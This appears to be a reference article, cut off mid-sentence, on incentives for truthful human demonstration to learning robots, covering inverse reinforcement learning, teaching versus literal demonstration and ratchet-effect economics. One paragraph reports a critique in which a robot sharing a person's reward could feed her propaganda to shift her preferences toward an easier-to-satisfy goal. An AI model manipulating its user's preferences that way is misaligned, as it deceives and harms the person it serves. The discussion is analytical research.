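# When It Pays a Person to Demonstrate Truthfully to a Learning Agent: Discounting, Time Horizons and Repeated Interaction

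## What a truthful demonstration is, and what can change it

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods by which a robot or program learns a task, or estimates what a person wants, by watching the person act. Engineers use these methods because many goals are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the well-known example of scrambling an egg. Nobody has a ready formula for scoring how well a robot does this, but most people can show it how. Here, a demonstration is an action or sequence of actions by a person from which a learner infers what the person wants. The learner is the robot or program that watches the person, updates its estimate of their preferences and acts on that estimate.

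The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is to copy it. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a program that has seen a driver turn right at a particular intersection learns to turn right there. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and finds the behaviour with the highest score by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would be best, or nearly so. A program that has the reward function can act in situations that nobody demonstrated. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended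 routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Most versions allow for mistakes by assuming that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with its value to her, so bad actions are rare but possible. The learner then applies Bayes's rule, under which the probability of a reward function given a demonstration is proportional to the function's prior probability times the probability of the demonstration under that function. Some ambiguity always remains, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour best. For example, someone who always takes the left-hand aisle may like that aisle or may take it because it is shorter.

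Copying and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that the person behaves as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this demonstration by expert, meaning that the person maximises her immediate reward and ignores how her action affects the robot's estimate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) adds the simplification that a person giving a new demonstration does not take her earlier ones into account. These assumptions are reasonable for a driver who has no idea that a car company is studying her lane changes, but much less reasonable for a person who knows what the record of her behaviour is for.

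### The warehouse

A worker picks items for customers' orders. For the first few weeks she earns a fixed amount per item, and a robot records her speed to estimate her comfortable pace. The operator then uses that estimate to set the pace of her later shifts, which pay a flat wage for keeping up. Suppose her comfortable pace is 100 items an hour. At the per-item rate, going faster would tire her more than the extra money is worth to her, and going slower would lose her money that she values more than the extra rest.

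If nobody were learning from her, she would work at 100. This is the literal demonstration, the action that is best for her in that round alone.

She could also work at 80 items an hour. The robot would then estimate her rate at 80, and her later shifts would be easier for the same wage, but she would lose the pay for 20 items for every hour she holds back. A departure from the literal demonstration that makes the estimate less accurate to her own advantage, as this one does, is a misreport, even if she never states anything false. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, describe the pay she forgoes as a natural cost of lying, because the demonstration has consequences for her whatever the robot later does.

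Now suppose that heavy items slow her to 70 an hour, and that she normally leaves them to colleagues because they pay badly. A robot that has only seen her handle light items will set too fast a pace for a mixed load. She gives a teaching demonstration if she takes a run of heavy orders to put the difference on record. She again gives up pay, but this time the robot's estimate improves.

The two departures can look much the same in the data, since both can produce a slow shift and lower pay. Telling them apart requires knowing how fast she is really comfortable working, which is what the robot has to estimate.

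Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied a similar case with a firm that fills online orders and paid a bonus on output relative to a target speed. They randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. In one, a worker's target for weeks 7 to 9 was the average of her own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the speed of experienced staff, so each extra item per hour in the earlier weeks raised her later target by half an item per hour. The other group had fixed targets over the same weeks. When high effort now makes money harder to earn later, workers are tempted to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

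### Two meanings of "truthful"

Much of the theory about when honesty pays comes from repeated sales, where a seller's pricing program learns what a buyer will pay. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, call a buyer truthful if she accepts a price exactly when it is no higher than the good's value to her. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) defines a lie as the refusal of a price below that value. Both definitions concern what is best for the buyer in the current round. They leave out whether the seller comes to hold a true belief, which is what most people expect from truthfulness.

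An example from Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, pulls the two meanings apart. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a literal walker has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time; if it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. Suppose the grass is in fact allowed, the robot starts at even odds, and she happens to take the pavement. Bayes's rule gives

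P(forbidden | pavement) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = ⅔.

She has been truthful in the first sense, but the robot's estimate is now less accurate. A walker who was trying to teach the robot would have deliberately crossed the grass. But a robot designed to expect teaching would do even worse with the literal walker, because it would treat her choice of the pavement as proof that the grass is off limits.

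People teach when they have a reason to. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first circulated in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had sixty people steer through a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or lost them points. Half just did the task. The other half knew that someone else would watch them and then play a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This second group wandered and doubled back over safe tiles, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average against 0.10 for the first group. There was no detectable difference in the points the two groups won for themselves. An off-the-shelf inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the second group, even though it was built on the assumption that nobody teaches.

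In most of the formal results, then, "truthful" means literal. A proof that truthful play is the person's best strategy guarantees literal behaviour. It guarantees an accurate estimate only if the learner's model of literal behaviour is right and the behaviour is informative enough. The vocabulary also shifts from author to author:

| Term | The person's payoff now | The learner's estimate | Other names |
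|---|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstration | Highest available | As good as its model of the person allows | truthful (Amin and colleagues), by expert (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues), doing (Ho and colleagues) |
| Teaching demonstration | Usually somewhat lower | More accurate | instructive (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues), showing (Ho and colleagues), pedagogic (Milli and Dragan) |
| Misreport | Lower | Less accurate, in her favour | strategic trajectory (Fickinger and colleagues), lie (*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*) |

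### Strategies and promises

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given the other player's strategy. If the robot takes the worker's speed at face value, her best response may be a speed of 80. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the literal demonstration is not always a best response, even when the person and robot receive the same reward, because the person can sometimes gain more by teaching the robot than she loses by departing from the literal demonstration.

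In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, but the outcome can still be bad for a player. Suppose the operator expects workers to hold back and adds 20 to whatever the robot records, and the worker still does best at 80. The estimate is then correct and her later pace is 100, the same as if she had been literal from the start, but holding back has lost her the pay. She cannot improve this outcome alone, because if she goes back to 100, the operator sets her pace at 120.

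A learning rule is incentive compatible if each person's best strategy is to report or demonstrate truthfully. The strong form requires truthfulness to be a dominant strategy, which means it is best for a person whatever the others do, so she doesn't have to guess how they will act. The weaker form only requires truthfulness to be best when everyone else is truthful too, so it gives less protection when several people teach the same robot and one of them suspects the others of lying.

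Commitment means that the learner's rule is fixed and public before the person chooses her strategy. In Amin and colleagues' model, the seller announces the pricing algorithm, and the buyer then studies it and picks the strategy that serves her best. Commitment lets the person work out what her behaviour will lead to, and lets the designer work out how she will behave. It does not by itself make honesty her best strategy, and a badly chosen rule is easier to exploit once it is public.

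Employers often cannot commit to future pay terms. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, review models in which management cannot bind itself to a pay scheme for several periods, and able workers usually imitate less able ones. Even a promise never to raise the target may not prevent this, since a firm can reclassify the job or move the worker to one with a worse rate.

### The weight of later rounds

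In the learning phase the person demonstrates, and in the deployment phase the learner acts on what it inferred. A misreport leaves her worse off during learning, and any benefit to her comes during deployment. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write a person's total payoff as a weighted sum of the value of her own demonstrations and the value to her of the robot's later behaviour. The relative weight on the learning phase rises with the number of demonstrations and falls the longer the robot is used. If a program never stops updating, the phases have no clear border, and each interaction is partly learning and partly deployment.

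People usually value a payoff less the later it arrives. The discount factor, δ (often written γ or β), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives two equivalent readings. The person may care less about the future, or she may care about it just as much but face a chance of 1−δ that the interaction ends in any given round. A patient person has a δ near 1, while a myopic person has a δ of 0 and counts only the present round.

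For the warehouse, the second reading is probably more useful because an operator can check it against staff records. Interest hardly matters between shifts, because a rate of 5 percent a year gives a δ of about 0.9998 between working days. But an agency worker with a one-in-ten chance of not returning after each shift has a δ of 0.9 even if she is perfectly patient. If she also values tomorrow at 0.99 of today, her δ is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

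Suppose an easier pace is worth 4 dollars a shift to her over the next five shifts, and δ is 0.9. Seen from today, the gain is

4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) = 4 × 3.686 = 14.74 dollars,

against 20 dollars without discounting. With δ at 0.5 it falls to 3.88 dollars. Whether either sum repays a slow learning phase depends on what the slowness costs her.

A person's effective horizon is the sum of her discount weights over all rounds, including the present one. With a discount factor of δ, this is about 1/(1−δ) in a long interaction, or 10 rounds at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If the interaction stops after T rounds, the sum is (1−δᵀ)/(1−δ), so six rounds at 0.9 give an effective horizon of 4.7. Amin and colleagues build their analysis on this quantity because, for a buyer with a short horizon, the later gains from manipulation don't make up for the early losses it requires. Some authors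 use the term differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines it as the number of rounds after which half the total weight has passed. At a δ of 0.95, that is about 13.5 rounds, whereas the sum is 20.

The learner's model of the task often includes its own discount factor, which weights one step of a route against the next. This differs from δ, which applies across rounds of interaction between the person and the learner.

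### What a designer has to settle, in order

The order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For instance, where interests fully agree, there is no misreport to deter.

1. Do the person and the learner want the same outcome? If so, departures from the literal demonstration will mostly be teaching, and the problem is to interpret them properly.
2. If not, does a misreport pay, once the loss in the learning phase is set against the discounted gain in deployment?
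3. How fast should the learner react? One that resets the pace after a single slow shift makes misreporting cheap. One that waits for months spends those months on a poor estimate.
4. Can future dealings be a stake? In a repeated game, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, puts it in his lecture notes, players can use what they know of past play to reward or punish one another.
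5. Are there several people? The demonstration that serves one of them best may then depend on what the others show.
6. What do people really do? Abeler and colleagues calculated that fully rational workers in their warehouse would slow down by at least 5.5 percent when their own speed set their later targets. The workers slowed by 0.1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from not slowing at all.

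## Checking whether the person and the learner want the same outcome

The easiest case for a designer is a learner whose only aim is to get the person what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward. She knows the parameter θ, which describes her preferences, and the robot has to infer it from what she does. Sharing her reward does not mean that the robot adopts her tastes. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her a cup rather than start wanting coffee itself.

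She has no motive to mislead such a robot. Suppose she could type any value of θ into its memory, and the robot would then choose the best action under that value. The true value would lead to the action that is best for her, and no false value could lead to a better one. This argument assumes that the robot acts well on what it believes. If a cooking robot always adds too much salt, she may do better to understate how much salt she likes.

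In practice, the person can convey θ to the learner only through her actions. These are few and have consequences of their own, so the literal demonstration is not always her best one.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1−θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. In the learning phase, the person makes two items and can choose (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0), where the first number is paperclips and the second is staples. In the deployment phase, the robot makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0).

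The reward is linear in θ, so the robot's choice depends only on the mean, m, of its distribution over θ. On average, 90 staples are worth 90(1−m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and the mixed batch is worth 50 for any m. The robot therefore makes only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

A literal demonstrator considers only the value of the two items she makes herself. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is as good a choice only at exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. A robot that expects literal demonstrations will infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its mean estimate is then 0.25, and it makes 90 staples.

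| She makes | Worth to her now | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth to her later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 2(1−θ) | 0.25 | (0,90) | 90(1−θ) | 92(1−θ) |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.5 | (50,50) | 50 | 51 |
| (2,0) | 2θ | 0.75 | (90,0) | 90θ | 92θ |

If she counts both rounds, the mixed pair beats two staples when 51 > 92(1−θ), which means θ > 41/92. It beats two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92. So she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for instance, the mixed pair gives her 0.02 less than two staples now but 4.1 more later, because the robot makes a mixed batch worth 50 to her instead of 90 staples worth 45.9.

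The robot has no reason to change its behaviour. Two staples now indicate a θ below 41/92, so the robot's mean estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best choice. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

The robot's estimate matters to her only because it affects what the robot chooses. Suppose θ is 0.42. If she makes two staples, the robot will estimate θ at 0.22, while the mixed pair would lead it to estimate 0.5, which is closer to the truth. She still makes two staples, because 90 staples are worth 52.2 to her and the mixed batch is worth only 50. Even a fully cooperative person can therefore leave the robot with a poor estimate, and an engineer who reuses that estimate for another task carries the error over.

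The paper does not discount the robot's round. The following extension is this reference's own calculation. If she gives that round a weight of δ, two staples are worth (2+90δ)(1−θ) to her and the mixed pair 1+50δ. The lower threshold is the θ that makes them equal:

1−θ = (1+50δ) / (2+90δ).

The upper threshold is its mirror image around 0.5, so the range of θ over which she teaches has a width of 5δ/(1+45δ). This is zero for a myopic person and grows with δ:

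| δ | She makes one of each for θ between | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.483 and 0.517 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 and 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 and 0.553 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.446 and 0.554 | 0.109 |

So more patience means more teaching, but most of the effect comes at very low values of δ, because the robot makes so much more than she does. Dividing the robot's output by ten has the same effect as dividing δ by ten. If the robot works for many rounds, δ in the formula becomes the sum of the weights on all those rounds, and the width approaches 1/9. It can't exceed that, because outside the range from 4/9 to 5/9 she doesn't want a mixed batch.

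### Teaching in larger problems

She could choose from only three actions in that example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot moving on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. In the learning phase a simulated person steers the robot, and in the deployment phase the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The value of each square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and the robot has to learn the weights. It always uses the same standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

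The literal demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The teaching demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) counts the features along the path, φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with her preferences, and η sets how much reward she will give up to bring the two counts closer. In the illustrated example, this path visited both valuable areas.

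Over 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, teaching beat the literal demonstration on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each): the reward the robot later lost through its errors, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the behaviour that each would produce. The robot also lost the least reward when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's behaviour. If it assumed that she acted at random, it learned nothing. If it assumed that she acted perfectly, many different preferences predicted the same path, so her demonstration couldn't show the robot which ones she had. The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running, so real users may well gain less from teaching.

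A person can teach more effectively when the robot is designed to expect teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a person and a robot who cook together. She wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. If she wants soup and isn't trying to teach, she may pick any ingredient it needs, often one that also belongs in the sandwich. In the best joint solution, she picks tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting adds no ingredient, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have taken tomatoes for soup. In simulations, the pair using this solution always made the right dish, while the pair using ordinary inverse reinforcement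 learning failed up to half the time.

The drawback is that she has to know what waiting means. The best joint solution is the best that two players can do if they agree on their strategies beforehand, which users of a kitchen robot usually haven't done. In another test with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired robots designed for the joint solution with people who did not teach. The success rate fell from over 90 percent to about 70 percent when these people chose their actions perfectly, and to about 40 percent when they made random errors.

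### Should the robot assume that it is being taught?

Milli and Dragan compare two kinds of robot. A literal robot interprets every demonstration as literal, and a teaching-minded robot interprets every demonstration as an attempt to teach. Each is right about some people and wrong about others, and they proved that one of the two mismatches is never worse than the other. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share. Then

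U(teaching, teaching-minded) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching-minded).

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the teaching-minded robot is the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, which is the purpose of her teaching. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A literal robot with a teaching person therefore does at least as well as a teaching-minded robot with a literal person, whatever the task.

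The proof compares the two mismatches, but which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. To address this, Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on the grid of coloured tiles, and measured how often each robot picked the true reward function out of eight. With people who were just doing the task, the teaching-minded robot did badly, as the proof suggests. With people who were trying to teach, it should have done better than the literal robot, but it did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant.

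Part of the reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so the way the model assumes. The literal model fitted 89.7 percent of the people just doing the task, but the teaching model fitted only 70.0 percent of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 percent taught, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell to 90 percent, which was still better than the robot using the literal model. Real teachers must therefore differ from the teaching model in other ways too. In an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, for example, people showing a partner which of three squares held a reward mostly took the paths that the teaching model predicted. But for one of the squares the model predicted no difference between showing and doing, and the people showing still swerved more, on an average of 0.83 trials against 0.26 for those just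 doing the task.

A better model of people does not necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot was no more accurate about the rewards. They show how this can happen using nine made-up observations and two models of behaviour. One model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the other does, but when used to infer goals from those actions, it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the other model. An engineer who selects a model of users by how well it predicts their next action may therefore select one that is worse at inferring their goals.

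A robot can also infer each person's teaching style as it goes. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot that sorts screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw. She may have picked it at random, or she may have picked the longest screw that still counts as short, which would give the robot much more information about the boundary. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of boundary and teaching style. After each of the person's actions, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that action under that combination. Over several rounds, it made fewer errors than robots that assumed a fixed style. It also recovered from wrongly assuming an even split between styles when 90 percent of the simulated users had one style.

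Losey and O'Malley then tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid, with 100 simulated users for each combination of task size and user accuracy. Inferring style and preferences together always lost less reward than assuming a style at either end of the range. But nearly all of these users behaved according to some version of the robot's model, and Losey and O'Malley note that real people may not. The method also assumes that a person's style stays the same whatever the robot does, so it would need to be extended to handle someone who becomes a better teacher as she gets to know the robot. It seems sensible to test this kind of robot on recorded demonstrations from real users with known preferences before relying on it, given what happened with the mixture model on human data.

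### Signals that cost nothing

A robot that helps while a task is under way can't wait for many demonstrations. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case where a literal robot can't be corrected in time. A person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks and have two left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person goes first.

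Someone who wants A will place her block at the side. Someone who wants B and acts literally will do so half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for A, then after a block at the side Bayes's rule gives

P(A | side) = b / (b + ½(1−b)) = 2b / (1+b).

This is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes B, even if the person wants A and has made the only correct move for A.

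Their method uses one round of reasoning. The robot works out what a literal person would do and how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond. It then works out what a person who foresees that response would do, and interprets her actions accordingly. Here this produces a simple code in which the side means A and the top means B. She loses nothing by using the code, since either order is equally good for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that where every goal can be signalled distinctly like this without loss, one round of reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the numbers of actions.

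Signals that took the teacher no extra effort also helped in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022). A simulated teacher could reach one goal by picking two coloured balls in either order, so it could choose the less ambiguous order. Across goals, the accuracy of inferring the goal from the demonstration was 82 percent with a naive teacher and 100 percent with one that avoided ambiguous demonstrations.

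Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the worry about misreading by arguing that a robot which responds to signals gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. That holds for people who use the code. Someone who wants B, knows nothing of any code and happens to start at the side will get A. If A has a prior probability of 20 percent, the error rates in their example work out as follows:

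| | People who act literally | People who use the code |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Teaching-minded robot | 40% | 0% |

The teaching-minded robot is better if more than half of the people use the code. If A has a prior probability of only 5 percent, that threshold rises to about 89 percent. A designer can get more people to use the code by telling them what the signals mean, which is probably easier than modelling how they behave without being told.

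### When the interests are opposed

All of this assumes that the robot serves the person's reward and that her reward is settled. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a critique of the cooperative model, questions the second assumption. If the robot can change what she pursues later, for example by feeding her effective propaganda early on, it in effect chooses which reward it will be judged by, and it has a motive to choose whichever is easier to satisfy. One reader replied that this is a minor failing, because no AI could be expected to know what a person wants if she can't work it out herself. Either way, a shared reward removes her motive to mislead the robot but doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave her preferences alone.

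At the other extreme, one side's gain is the other's loss. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models a network attacker who knows his own goal and a defender who has to infer it from his moves. The attacker wants to reach that goal while keeping the defender unsure what it is.

They illustrate this with a thief who values an item from a museum at 2/3 and one from a gallery at 1/3. In each of two rounds, the thief picks a building to rob and a guard picks one to watch. If they pick the same one, the thief's expected gain is halved. Old records wrongly suggest that the thief prefers the gallery. A guard who trusts them watches the gallery both times and loses 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. A guard who ignores them tosses a coin in the first round and loses 1/2 on average. After seeing the thief go to the museum, this guard watches it in the second round and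 loses 1/3, for a total of 5/6.

In this account the thief goes straight for what he wants. The same numbers show when he would do better to pretend (this calculation is not in the paper). If he visits the gallery first, he gains only 1/4 on average, but a guard who takes the visit at face value will watch the gallery next and leave him the museum for 2/3. With a weight of δ on the second round, pretending pays if

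1/4 + (2/3)δ > 1/2 + (1/3)δ,

which means δ > 3/4. A guard who foresees this should put less trust in the first visit. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues developed computes strategies for both sides that allow for it.

On random simulated networks, their defender held the attacker to a lower reward than a defender who relied on past attacks, partly because the attacker's aims in the simulations generally differed from those in the old data. Their own explanation is that the attacker "can only deceive for so long", because he gains nothing unless he eventually goes for his target. Hiding can also lower a person's own reward. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how someone under observation can deliberately choose worse actions so that the observer reconstructs his strategy poorly.

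### Placing a real system

Most systems lie between these extremes. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, give the example of a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. Both want to avoid a collision, but each also wants to get across. Their algorithm learns the other party's reward however closely it matches the learner's own. But in their model, that party's behaviour depends only on the current situation, not on what the learner believes. The model therefore leaves out a pedestrian who steps out boldly today so that cars will yield to her tomorrow.

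A designer can start with the question from the beginning of this section: if the person could type the estimate in herself, would she type the truth? These signs help to answer it:

| What to look at | Interests probably shared | Interests probably opposed in part |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the learner and can change its goal | The person, or a firm she pays for good results | Her employer, a seller, an insurer or an opponent |
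| Who bears the cost of its choices | Whoever also gets the benefit | She bears the cost and someone else gets the benefit |
| Which errors she would welcome | None | Errors in one direction, such as too low a pace |
| What else the estimate affects | Nothing outside the task | Her pay, the prices she is offered or her job |

Who owns a learner does not always show whether it has the same goal as the person teaching it. A company's navigation program may have exactly the driver's goal, while a speaker the driver owns may pass what it learns to advertisers. If a robot serves a whole household, it is also unclear whose reward it should share, a question that comes up again with learners that have several teachers.

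The person and the learner can also want the same outcome for one quantity but not for another within the same system. The warehouse worker has good reason to show the robot which shelves are hard to reach, because an accurate record makes her shifts easier and the operator's orders faster. The robot can therefore largely trust her route through the shelves, even if it has to doubt that her speed reflects her comfortable pace.

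## Calculating whether a misreport pays

Whether the warehouse worker benefits overall from slowing down depends on how much she loses during the false demonstration, how much she gains later, how long each phase lasts and her discount factor. The calculations in the next three subsections are this reference's own. They assume one worker with a fixed comfortable pace and a robot that treats the speed she shows as that pace.

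### A learning phase of fixed length

Suppose the robot watches her for n shifts and then sets her pace permanently. Let c be her net loss in each slow shift, after allowing for the extra rest, and let g be her gain from the easier pace in each later shift. Assume for now that she has to work slowly in all n shifts, because a single shift at her real pace would show the robot that she can work faster.

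Seen from the first learning shift, n slow shifts cost her

c(1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹) = c(1−δⁿ)/(1−δ).

The easier pace starts one shift after the learning phase ends, when the weight is δⁿ. If it lasts indefinitely, it is worth gδⁿ/(1−δ). Honesty is best when the cost is at least as large as the gain. The factor 1−δ cancels, which leaves c(1−δⁿ) ≥ gδⁿ, or

δⁿ ≤ c/(c+g).

The left-hand side is the share of her effective horizon that falls in the deployment phase. If δ is the chance that she returns for another shift, the left-hand side is also the probability that she will still be there when the easier pace begins.

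Now suppose a slow shift costs her 2 dollars and the easier pace is worth 3 dollars a shift. The right-hand side is then 2/5, or 0.4.

| Learning shifts | Honesty is best if δ is at most | Effective horizon at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.7 shifts |
| 10 | 0.91 | 11 shifts |
| 50 | 0.98 | 55 shifts |

A designer who knows δ can instead solve for n. For the agency worker, the designer needs 9 learning shifts at a δ of 0.9, 18 at 0.95 and 92 at 0.99. As a rule of thumb, the learning phase has to last about ln(1+g/c) effective horizons, which is 0.92 with these numbers. Because of the logarithm, patience matters more than the size of the stakes. At a δ of 0.95, tripling g to 9 dollars raises the requirement from 18 shifts to 34, while raising δ to 0.99 multiplies it by about five.

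A short deployment phase helps the designer. Without discounting, and with m deployment shifts, the worker pays 2n dollars to gain 3m, so honesty requires 2n ≥ 3m. A robot that will set her pace for 100 shifts would have to watch her for 150. If she is perfectly patient and the deployment phase has no end, no learning phase is long enough. With both discounting and a limit of m shifts, the condition is

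δⁿ ≤ c/(c + g(1−δᵐ)).

At a δ of 0.95 and with 20 deployment shifts, this reduces the requirement from 18 learning shifts to 14.

The operator can calculate the pay she loses in a slow shift, but this is only an upper limit on c, because she also gets some rest. A cautious designer should use a lower figure.

### When a few slow shifts are enough

The condition is much less reassuring if she doesn't have to work slowly throughout the learning phase. Suppose k slow shifts are enough to mislead the robot, whenever they occur. She will choose the last k, because that postpones the cost, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≤ c/(c+g). If ten slow shifts are enough in a learning phase of 50, the threshold for δ is 0.91 instead of 0.98, the same as if the learning phase lasted only ten shifts.

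A robot that sets her pace at the average of her recorded speeds falls in between. Each slow shift lowers the pace by 1/n of the full amount, which gains her g/n in every later shift. She is most tempted to fake the last learning shift, and she is honest even then only if n ≥ gδ/(c(1−δ)).

| δ | Learning shifts needed if one honest shift exposes her | Learning shifts needed if the robot takes an average |
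|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 149 |

If a robot averages over 20 shifts and δ is 0.95, the learning phase is long enough to make working slowly throughout unprofitable for the worker. But she does best to work at her real pace for the first 13 shifts and slow down for the last 7. When a learning phase has a known end, the demonstrations just before it therefore deserve the most suspicion.

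### A learner that keeps updating

The pattern reverses if the robot adjusts her pace after every shift and never stops learning. Suppose that a slow shift costs her 2 dollars and lowers her later pace slightly, which is worth 0.50 dollars in each shift she has left. Without discounting, it pays only if more than four shifts remain. With discounting, it pays if

0.5(δ + δ² + … + δᴿ) > 2,

where R is the number of shifts remaining. Even if R is infinite, the left-hand side only reaches 0.5δ/(1−δ), which is more than 2 only if δ is above 0.8.

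| δ | Shifts that must remain for a slow shift to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 8 |
| 0.8 or less | It never pays |

A perfectly patient worker on a 30-shift contract therefore has a reason to hold back in the first 25 shifts but not in the last 5. Her early demonstrations are less reliable than her late ones, which is a problem because the robot has the least information about her at the start. The operator can use the late demonstrations to check for holding back. If many people speed up in the last week of their contracts, they were probably holding back before, although some of the increase may come from practice.

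This only works if she knows when she will leave. If she faces the same chance of leaving after every shift, her prospects never change, so her early demonstrations are as reliable as her later ones.

### The ratchet effect

So far the robot has been naive. An operator who expects workers to hold back will treat a slow shift with suspicion, and workers will take that into account. Economists worked through this problem in research on the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) gives the example of an efficient typist who soon finds herself overloaded with work. The paper models a central planner and a factory, where only the people running the factory know whether it is productive or unproductive. In each of two periods, the planner offers a fixed payment and a bonus per unit of output, and sets the second-period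 terms after seeing the first-period output.

The planner always sets those terms so that an unproductive factory just breaks even. A productive factory can therefore make a surplus in the second period, but only while the planner thinks that it may be unproductive. To keep that doubt alive, it has to produce as little in the first period as an unproductive factory would. Let A be the profit it gives up by doing so, and let S(v) be its second-period surplus if the planner puts the probability that it is unproductive at v. This surplus rises with v. If the planner starts with a probability of v₀, there are three cases:

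| Cost of hiding | What a productive factory does | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| A ≥ δS(1) | Produces its normal output | Everything |
| Between δS(v₀) and δS(1) | Hides some of the time, at random | Something |
| A ≤ δS(v₀) | Always hides | Nothing |

The top row is the condition from the fixed learning phase with n = 1, which requires the loss now to be at least the discounted gain later. The model also makes the gain depend on how convincing the lie is. If every productive factory hides its productivity, low output is uninformative, so the planner's estimate stays at v₀.

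When δ is small enough, the planner can offer the same bonus as in a one-period relationship, and the factory is honest. When δ is 1, that bonus no longer gets full honesty. The planner can respond by offering a higher bonus in the first period, which normally makes it more expensive to hold back. In the worked example by Freixas and colleagues, where the cost of production rises with the square of output, the bonus that ensures honesty is

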